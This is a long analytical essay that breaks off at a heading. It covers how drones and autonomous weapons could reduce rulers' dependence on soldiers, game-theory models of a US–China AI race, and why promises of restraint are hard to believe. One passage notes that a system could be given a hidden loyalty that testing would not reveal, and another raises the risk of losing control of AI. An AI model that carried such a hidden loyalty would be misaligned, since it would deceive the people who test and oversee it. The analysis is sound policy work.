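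East Germany's government fell despite its huge security staff. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where police and soldiers were waiting. Local officials and commanders decided within a few hours, without clear orders from Berlin, not to attack the marchers. An automated force would have followed whatever instructions it had, so the outcome might have depended on one or two leaders in the capital.

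### What drones can do in late 2026

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and need few human operators. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because a person may still choose its targets.

Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing soldiers on the battlefield. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an attack in December 2024 in which a Ukrainian brigade took Russian positions using only ground and air drones, which soldiers piloted from off the battlefield. Both sides have since used fully autonomous drones that killed enemy soldiers, although such weapons have only begun to affect strategy. Ukraine ordered 10,000 of them in 2024, a small part of its total drone production, according to the writer James Kingston (2025).

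The drone swarms in regular use were still small when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on them. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of that reporting, describes software from Swarmer, an American start-up. A person marks the targets and authorises the attack, and the drones coordinate which of them will strike and when. A typical mission used three drones and a crew of three, or about one person per drone. Swarmer had successfully tested the software with 25 drones and was preparing a test with 100.

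China calls its plan to build AI into its armed forces "intelligentisation" and treats it as a central goal of military modernisation. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. This report is weak evidence of what a swarm could do against an enemy that jams its signals, but somewhat better evidence of what it could do in crowd control, because protesters rarely have jammers.

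The Pentagon is setting up a command to unite its drone efforts, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). Under a memo dated 30 November, the command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Bringing more drones under one command would make it more important who controls that command and what orders it can refuse, though the plan is not a sign that the government intends to use drones against Americans.

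### Attacks on civilians

The best-documented drone attacks on civilians have taken place around Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian forces. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry reported that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians in the area since July 2024. It concluded that the attacks were part of a deliberate policy and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. By October 2025 the commission had found similar attacks in two neighbouring regions and put the death toll at more than 200. It also concluded that the attacks had forced people to flee, and classed this as a further crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians.

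The drones used in Kherson carried cameras, so their operators could see whom they were attacking. The drones struck people on foot, in cars and in ambulances, and videos of the attacks appeared on Russian social media channels. These attacks are evidence against the hope that drone operators will refuse to kill civilians they can see. The city was not completely disarmed, since the Ukrainian army was defending it.

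In March 2025, a Haitian government task force, with help from foreign contractors, began using drones to attack the armed gangs that controlled most of the capital. That September, a drone strike in a poor district killed at least eight children near a place where a gang leader was preparing to hand out birthday presents. The government was fighting gangs that its police could not defeat, not suppressing protest, but governments with worse motives could also come to use drones to make up for a shortage of police.

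Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that turned against it, have both killed civilians with drones. In December 2025 drones struck a kindergarten and a hospital in the town of Kalogi. The World Health Organization counted 114 dead, including 63 children, and local officials blamed the Rapid Support Forces.

The attacks in Kherson, Haiti and Sudan show that armed forces can find enough people willing to attack civilians from a distance, even before automation reduces the number they need. The attacks do not show how autonomous weapons would behave, because people directed the drones in Kherson and Haiti, and there is no good evidence that machines chose the victims in Sudan.

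### Technicians, suppliers and breakdowns

Drones can still require a lot of people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator in the air around the clock took 168 people, more than it needed for an F-16 fighter mission. Small drones need far less support, but someone has to charge, repair, transport and update them. Severini expects people to move from combat into this kind of work, where they could still refuse to cooperate.

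However, a strike by technicians might ground a fleet only after several days or weeks, while drones that are already charged could attack a crowd within an hour. Such strikes would therefore protect people better against a long occupation than against a massacre. A ruler could also threaten the technicians, though they might then quietly do their work badly.

Dependence on suppliers gives companies power. Severini argues that military power is shifting from citizens to the firms that make the machines, and gives a recent example from the war in Iran. SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which subscription the armed forces needed to control their drones, and each drone ended up costing twice as much. A government could nationalise such a firm, but Severini thinks the best employees might then leave. Kingston warns that foreign suppliers could withhold updates or switch weapons off remotely.

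A foreign supplier's ability to switch off weapons could protect people living under a small dictatorship, if the supplier's government cared about those people and no other country offered a replacement. In a country that makes its own weapons, a ruler who depended on suppliers in the same way would need the consent of a few executives instead of a million soldiers. Executives can refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Severini notes that companies have not yet coordinated such objections, so a government can often turn to a competitor.

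Many robots also work badly outside demonstrations. *Swords and Shields*, an article on AI and the balance between attack and defence, describes how Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, performed in Syria. The vehicle had trouble spotting enemies more than 1.25 miles away, its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving, and its remote control had a shorter range than expected. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more broadly that military AI depends on orderly institutions. A collapsing government might not be able to keep an automated force running.

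Repression requires less capable automated weapons than war does. The government knows the streets, holds identity records and can control the phone network. A ruler who mainly wants to frighten people can also accept errors that would worry a general trying to avoid hitting friendly troops. Errors would still be a political risk, since killing bystanders could lead more people to protest.

The effect of hacking is harder to judge. Exploiting a single flaw in shared software might disable 10,000 machines at once, whereas 10,000 soldiers would each have to be persuaded to disobey. That could help citizens in a crisis, but the most capable hackers mostly work for states or large companies, and someone who broke into the software might take control of the machines instead of switching them off.

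### Whether drones favour rulers or rebels

Cheap drones might help people resist their government. *Rogues with Robots* (Moreland, 2025) describes how armed groups have used them against much stronger opponents. In January 2024, a drone from the militia Kataib Hezbollah killed three American service members in Jordan. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a rebel group damaged military and civilian aircraft at the Goma airport. In 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities despite an advanced air defence system, and briefly cut the world's oil supply by 5%. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed that attack, although most Western analysts suspected Iran was involved.

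Most of these groups had help from a state. Iran supplies the Houthis and several militias, and Rwanda backs the rebels who attacked Goma. Cheap drones make such alliances more useful but do not give ordinary citizens the same power.

In Myanmar, the advantage shifted from resistance groups to the army within a few years. After the army took power in 2021, resistance groups began to arm commercial drones, and the army was slow to respond. A coalition of ethnic armies used large numbers of these drones in an offensive that began in October 2023, and had captured a regional military headquarters by August 2024. The army then acquired more drones and jamming equipment, much of it from China, and retook several towns in 2025. Drones were only part of the reason. China also put pressure on the rebels, and the army had begun conscripting young people, which shows that it still needed soldiers.

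The war suggests that rebels can gain from adopting a new weapon early, while governments gain later from having more money and better access to foreign suppliers. If each generation of drones gave rebels another head start, the advantage could keep shifting between the two sides. AI may shorten that head start, because software that coordinates thousands of drones is most useful to the side that can afford that many.

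Defences against drones also tend to favour governments. Moreland notes that the Shahed-136, a common Iranian attack drone, flies at about 115 miles an hour, slowly enough for machine guns to shoot it down, and that nets can protect important buildings. A government can put both around a palace, but protesters cannot easily protect a moving crowd. A government that feared them would probably also ban them from owning jammers. Kherson has put nets over some of its streets, but it has a local government and an army on its side.

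Even a successful drone attack can hurt the movement that carries it out. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that officials and soldiers unite when insurgents threaten their lives, and violent campaigns have done far worse than nonviolent ones since 2010. If a protest movement uses cheap drones to assassinate officials, it could lose the defections it needs.

Kingston wants Britain to teach people how drones work, so that they can understand and control the machines that defend them. Widespread drone skills helped Ukraine against Russia, but they would help citizens less against a government that already controlled the factories, the airspace and the suppliers. Drones seem likely to help armed groups that hold territory and have a foreign sponsor, and to help rulers against unarmed people in cities.

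### Obedient soldiers

Rulers have carried out violent repression with human forces, so automated weapons may seem to add little. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more. Chenoweth cites Syria and Bahrain, whose governments used force against peaceful movements in 2011 and survived. Syria's government did not fall until 2024, when an armed offensive overthrew it. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed thousands of people during protests, mostly within a few days. The Iranian government acknowledged 3,117 deaths, and human rights groups reported many more.

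Peace Science Digest, which summarises academic research, reports that governments used some lethal force against 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Mass killing is less common. Between 1955 and 2013, governments used it against 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones. The rate may be lower for nonviolent campaigns partly because governments doubt that soldiers would obey orders to kill peaceful protesters, though governments also have less reason to kill large numbers of people who are not shooting at them.

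Rulers who doubt that their soldiers would fire on protesters can recruit outsiders, as Bahrain has. Its monarchy is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia, and it has long recruited Sunni foreigners into its security forces. During mass protests in 2011, it also invited in troops from Saudi Arabia. These men had few friends or relatives among the protesters. Automated weapons would offer any ruler a force with no ties to the population.

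Automation would therefore change the most in countries where soldiers would refuse orders to shoot, probably including established democracies, and the least where security forces already obey such orders. A country's record of restraint is less reassuring if it rests on the conscience of soldiers whom machines could replace.

### Machines that refuse

AI systems might refuse unlawful orders. 80,000 Hours worries that someone could train military systems to be loyal to a head of state instead of to the law, which implies that developers could also train them to put the law first. Unlike a soldier, a machine that followed the law would not act out of panic or revenge, and nobody could threaten its family. If it kept a record of every order, investigators could later see who gave each one.

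This kind of protection depends on the people who build and control the system. A government could choose a more obedient model from the start, or retrain a model if it has the weights. Someone could also give a system a hidden loyalty that testing might not reveal.

Lawfulness can also be hard to judge at the moment it matters. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens gathered outside, and many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Enough members got into the building to vote the decree down within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited both the citizens and the soldiers' reluctance.

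An automated force would have had to decide that night whether the president's order was valid. If it was designed to obey him until a court ruled otherwise, it might have cleared the building before the vote. If it could refuse any order it judged unlawful, a government might not be able to rely on it in a real emergency, and a flaw in its judgement would affect every machine at once. The South Korean soldiers could hesitate, each to a different degree, without settling the legal question, and this gave other people time to act. Designers could build in some delay, for example by requiring several officials to approve any use of force against civilians, but a ruler who wanted to act quickly would have a reason to remove it.

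### When the attacker is a foreign power

A foreign government also depends on the consent of its soldiers, but those soldiers come from its own country. Stephan and Chenoweth note that differences of culture, religion and language may reduce a movement's influence over its opponent. Foreign soldiers are also less likely to have relatives in the crowd. An occupier that wants the population's labour still needs some cooperation, but one that wants only territory may prefer that people leave.

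East Timor became independent despite these disadvantages. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 it had destroyed most of the armed resistance. Almost a third of the population had died. The independence movement then changed strategy, and from 1988 students and other activists organised nonviolent protests. In November 1991 Indonesian troops shot into a funeral procession in the capital, Dili, and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded the shooting, and the footage caused outrage abroad.

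After the massacre the East Timorese set out to win over Indonesians, many of whom also opposed President Suharto and his army. They studied at Indonesian universities, protested in Indonesian cities and climbed into foreign embassies in Jakarta to get attention. Suharto fell in 1998, and his successor allowed a referendum the following year. Almost 80% voted for independence. Indonesian-backed militias then destroyed much of the country, and an Australian-led force had to restore order.

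East Timor therefore owed its independence partly to allies among the occupier's own citizens, foreign journalists who reported what happened and other states that were willing to send troops. An occupier that used autonomous weapons would have fewer soldiers who could come home wounded or describe what they had seen. Its citizens might take less notice of the occupation, especially if the government controlled the news. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) similarly warns that wars may become more frequent because leaders will no longer face the political consequences of their own soldiers' deaths. Wars could become more frequent even if each one killed fewer civilians.

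A stronger power would not necessarily attack a country that restrained its own military AI. Most states have little to gain from conquest and can usually get what they want from a neighbour more cheaply through trade. Other governments might also punish the attacker or defend the victim. But a population that could neither fight nor threaten to withhold useful work would depend heavily on that outside help.

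A country could reduce this danger by limiting weapons suited to attack while keeping those that protect its cities, such as jammers and nets, which pose little threat to its citizens. But a government that bought a large stock of armed drones to stop an invasion could turn them on its own people. Giving up the drones would make a coup harder, but it would also make the country easier to invade. A government that faces a hostile neighbour will probably keep them, and its citizens may want it to.

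## Why rival powers find it hard to hold back

A government that keeps armed drones because of a hostile neighbour might gladly scrap them if the neighbour did too. Similarly, two countries can both prefer mutual restraint in AI to a race and still end up racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this happens and what might prevent it.

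### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to hold back on AI or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoffs, and B faces the same choice. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. A penalty of more than one point for racing would solve it, if somebody could impose one.

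Repetition can also help. Suppose the countries face this choice repeatedly, and each holds back until the other cheats, then races in every later round. A country that cheats gains one point now and loses two in each later round, so restraint is the better choice if the chance of another round is above a third. If cheating goes unnoticed for an extra round, that chance has to be above about 58%. But if one round of successful racing gave a country a decisive strategic advantage, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

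If an uncontrolled race is so dangerous to its winner that a country racing alone gets only 2, A would rather hold back if B holds back (3 against 2) and race if B races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts, though any one could leave to catch a hare. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, the expected value to A is 3p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing, so holding back is better if p is more than 1/2.

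A can also limit the harm it would suffer if it held back and B raced. If early warning let A respond before it had fallen hopelessly behind, its payoff from restraining alone might rise from 0 to 0.5. Restraint would then be A's better choice if p were more than 1/3. The resilience measures that Frelinger and Mueller propose, which include ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, could have a similar effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra half point would not change A's choice, because racing would still be better whatever B did.

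### Which game governments think they are playing

Whether a government holds back depends heavily on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of its own AI. Suppose it values a safe victory over a rival that holds back at 4, mutual restraint at 3, and losing control at 0. Racing is then worse than mutual restraint if the chance of losing control exceeds 25%. If it values losing control at −8 instead, the threshold falls to about 8%.

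The usual case for racing is that if one country does not build superintelligence, a worse one will. A forum post, *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the game theory behind this. So do Katzke and Futerman, who call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They start from the assumptions that motivate racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a race raises the risks of war and of losing control, so a state that wants to survive should prefer joint restraint.

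*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. They may still accelerate when the risks are greater, but cooperation becomes more stable. Dasdan (2026) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the game is a prisoner's dilemma for only part of the range of values. The report also assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so the two cannot jointly decide not to build it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper by Root (2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

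Experts disagree about the payoffs of racing and holding back. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their views into three groups. Believers in dominance expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower the rest, which makes it very attractive to race while rivals hold back and disastrous to hold back while they race. Those who expect extinction think humanity will probably lose control whoever wins, so winning would bring no benefit. A third group expects AI to replace a lot of human work without letting any country overpower the others, so they see falling behind as damaging but survivable.

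Suppose government A is confident of controlling its AI and values racing alone at 4, while government B is worried and values it at 2. A will race whatever B does. If B knows this, it will race too, because it then gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. A single overconfident government is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other would have kept an agreement. Convincing only Beijing or only Washington of the dangers would achieve little.

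### Cutting corners to finish first

Countries also choose how carefully to develop AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal model of this choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

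Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

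| | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more relative to cutting corners. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Knowledge of capabilities also adds danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

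This last result offers some support to people who want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country use some of the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Trying to build a lead may also make the rival try harder. The model leaves out this effect because its teams choose only once.

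Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race over time. In an illustrative calculation, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the gap between the two percentages is more informative than either number alone. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would reduce the chance only to about 54%.

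In Gan's model, companies race partly to win the market and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the market first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. That share falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, and it is also lower if the other motive is removed first. Sharing the winnings might therefore slow a race considerably. If every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, but in practice companies publish late and keep some research private. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. The model's companies have similar aims, and hostile governments might respond less.

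### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have studied when such restraint could last without an enforceable agreement. Their models have two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

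*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Once AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and mutual racing is not. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

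Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both moved only as fast as safety allowed. Both would prefer the slower pace only if racing carried more than about a 10% annual risk of disaster. They would tolerate such a high risk because they count only their own lost profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives should want to slow down at a much lower level of risk.

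When one company is behind in this model, only the leader holds back. The follower races, while the leader moves a chosen distance ahead of safety and then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. For the United States, this might mean watching China close the gap, which few presidents would want to defend. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

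Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines companies' decisions about whether to stop racing for good. Racing until disaster can become self-enforcing if companies learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can at first make matters worse, because each company waits for the other to stop before it does.

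Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas in later models it mostly makes restraint easier. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model cannot respond to what they learn about each other. Since governments can respond, the later models are probably a better guide to their behavior. But information about who is ahead could still do harm if governments cannot tell whether a rival is slowing down.

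Experimental evidence also suggests that the country in second place may be more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Participants often chose it even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%, and once both players had chosen it, they tended to keep doing so. Governments may behave differently, because they have much more to lose than volunteers in a game and also have advisers and treaties.

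### The security dilemma

A country may speed up only because it wants to be safe, although the models treat racing as an attempt to win. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its safety make others less safe, so they take similar steps. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the problem in 1978, sometimes as a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes as a stag hunt. The dilemma is worst when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones.

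The same AI can often be used for defence or attack. A model that finds security flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in its rival's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

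Rival powers have found it hard to count even each other's missiles. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the following years catching up.

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race could go wrong in three ways: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. Fear of falling behind makes war more likely by tempting governments to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, which leaves less time to think in a crisis. It also makes loss of control more likely by diverting time and money from safety research and encouraging secrecy. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey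 found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Safety research is one area where a country can help itself by helping its rival, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method that made AI much safer would also make racing alone more attractive, so the race would be harder to stop, though less deadly. In the earlier example, such a method could raise the lone racer's payoff from 2 back towards 4 and turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

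### Why promises are hard to believe

Governments in a prisoner's dilemma face a commitment problem. Each has a reason to break a promise to hold back, so neither should believe the other's promise. Promises are more useful in a stag hunt, because a country that expects its rival to hold back wants to do the same. Even there, as the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990, a promise is weak evidence of what a country will do. A country that secretly plans to race gets a payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if it doesn't, so it would make the same promise as an honest country.

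Patell and Guest examine an even harder promise: how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They give two reasons for doubt. First, a penalty large enough to deter the United States today could look trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Second, its intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because great power changes what the existing leaders want. For example, the United States joined the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, then left it under a new president in 2018.

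A government can try to make a promise more believable by accepting some loss. Patell and Guest show that accepting the loss in advance does not work here, because an aggressive government has the most to gain from being left alone until it is dominant and would accept the loss as willingly as a peaceful one. The loss has to fall only on a government that breaks its promise, and it has to be at least as large as what that government would gain. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100 and its reputation at 20, it would sacrifice its reputation. A dominant country would also need other countries' goodwill less, and its voters might not punish their government for breaking a promise to an adversary.

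Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, none of them sufficient alone. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The Pentagon could give Congress more information about secret weapons developed with AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike or covert attack. A law requiring this would need careful wording, since a 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might have excluded an hour-long attack by machines.

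They also describe more speculative mechanisms:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.
- It could build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked, or that switch off when they cross a border.
- A system could automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike.

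The Iran agreement is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. Any participant could start a process that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it, and Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. But that process targeted a much weaker country. A dominant United States might take its chips back by force or build new weapons without the restrictions, and either side might try to fool the sensors. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

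However, modest measures to reassure rivals might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war, since they cannot be sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage or abuse it. The reassurance might also need to last only until they caught up.

### Comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Governments have agreed to limit other dangerous technologies despite the same problems of trust. Dasdan rates AI against three of these technologies, relying on personal judgement, and concludes that AI will be harder to restrain in most respects.

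| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Limited, mainly military | High, mainly military | Extreme, both military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Nearly impossible |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Both stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
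| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |

AI is harder to give up than nerve gas mainly because the same technology has both military and economic value. A country that gives up nerve gas loses one unreliable weapon and keeps its chemical industry. A country that stops developing more capable AI may give up new medicines and faster growth as well as better weapons. Companies and armies would each keep pushing for development even if the other stopped. Governments have restricted commercially valuable products before, such as the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers could replace those gases.

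Governments may also have to agree on limits to superintelligence before anyone has built it, whereas they could learn from seeing chemical and nuclear weapons used. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1993. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after Hiroshima. Dasdan guesses that governments would have less time to limit superintelligence.

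Armies can adopt a technology quickly when survival is at stake, as they have with drones in Ukraine. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and a forecast for 2025 was more than twice as high. By one account, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range, which gives both sides a strong reason to let drones steer themselves. But countries already at war have little interest in mutual limits, so this example is weaker evidence of what rivals could agree to in peacetime.

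The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI and too generous to the older agreements. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest bioweapons programme in history. Developing the most advanced AI, by contrast, takes huge numbers of chips, almost all of them made by TSMC. It may be easier to restrain a few companies with enormous data centres than everyone with a laboratory, at least until developers need far fewer chips to reach the same capability.

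### Is China racing?

Much of the American case against restraint assumes that China would continue regardless. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and little sign of that goal in China's public statements or behaviour. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

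In 2017 China's government said it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its AI Plus plan of 2025 concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. That year, Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying an Nvidia chip that the US government had just agreed to let them import. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably have let companies buy the chips, although one preparing for a long contest might prefer to build up its own suppliers.

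Chinese companies can be more ambitious than their government. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the firms aiming for superintelligence, and its chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Chinese models have also stayed within months of the American frontier despite a severe shortage of chips, which takes determined effort. The US government could find it hard to tell an effort to stay close behind from an effort to reach superintelligence first.

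Public evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme. China's present behaviour also does not show what it would do with more chips, because it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and may be adapting to that limit. The evidence is strong enough to reject the confident claim that China is already racing towards superintelligence, but it does not show that China would stop if the United States did.

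The American position is not entirely consistent either. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. But the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. If the government believed it was in a race for world domination, it would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that help it compete.

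The United States and China each react to what the other does. When a Google DeepMind system beat the world's best players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. From 2022, American limits on chip exports gave China a stronger reason to develop its own chips. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could push China to join one, which it has not yet done.

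The United States started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. Germany had decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that it had no bomb. The project continued anyway, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds. American AI companies would likewise have commercial reasons to continue if China stopped, so a Chinese offer of restraint would achieve little unless the US government could also restrain the companies.

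## What synchronised action would mean

In synchronised action, several powers would adopt a reform or a restraint at the same time, each on condition that the others did the same. For example, China would agree to hold back on AI only if the United States did too, and vice versa.

Synchronised action is conditional, which distinguishes it from several similar ideas. A country that acts unilaterally goes ahead whatever the others do. If it hopes they will copy it, it is leading by example. Anthropic says it tries to do this among companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Allies can coordinate among themselves while trying to keep outsiders behind, as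 they do with export controls on chips. One state could also win the race and forbid everyone else to compete, but that would create the concentration of power that reformers want to prevent.

Countries can act "at the same time" without acting on the same day, as long as none has to go so far ahead of the others that it would suffer badly if they stopped.

### The case for acting together

The case for synchronised action begins with the claim that one country cannot achieve some aims alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably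 gain a couple of years. These estimates may be too low, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal.

International agreement matters most for long pauses, taxes on capital that can move abroad, and limits on weapons, and less for a citizens' dividend or public ownership.

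Each major power must also prefer joint restraint to a race. This is currently the weakest part of the case. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and both governments dismissed calls for a slowdown in September 2026. A government's preferences can also differ from those of its citizens. For example, two rulers might agree not to threaten each other while each automates his own police.

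Even governments that prefer joint restraint need some confidence that the others will keep to it, and a way to find out in time if they don't. Cheating is easier to notice in a large data centre than in a drone's software. The last premise is that enforcing the agreement does not create a danger as bad as the one it removes, which depends a lot on how the agreement is designed.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

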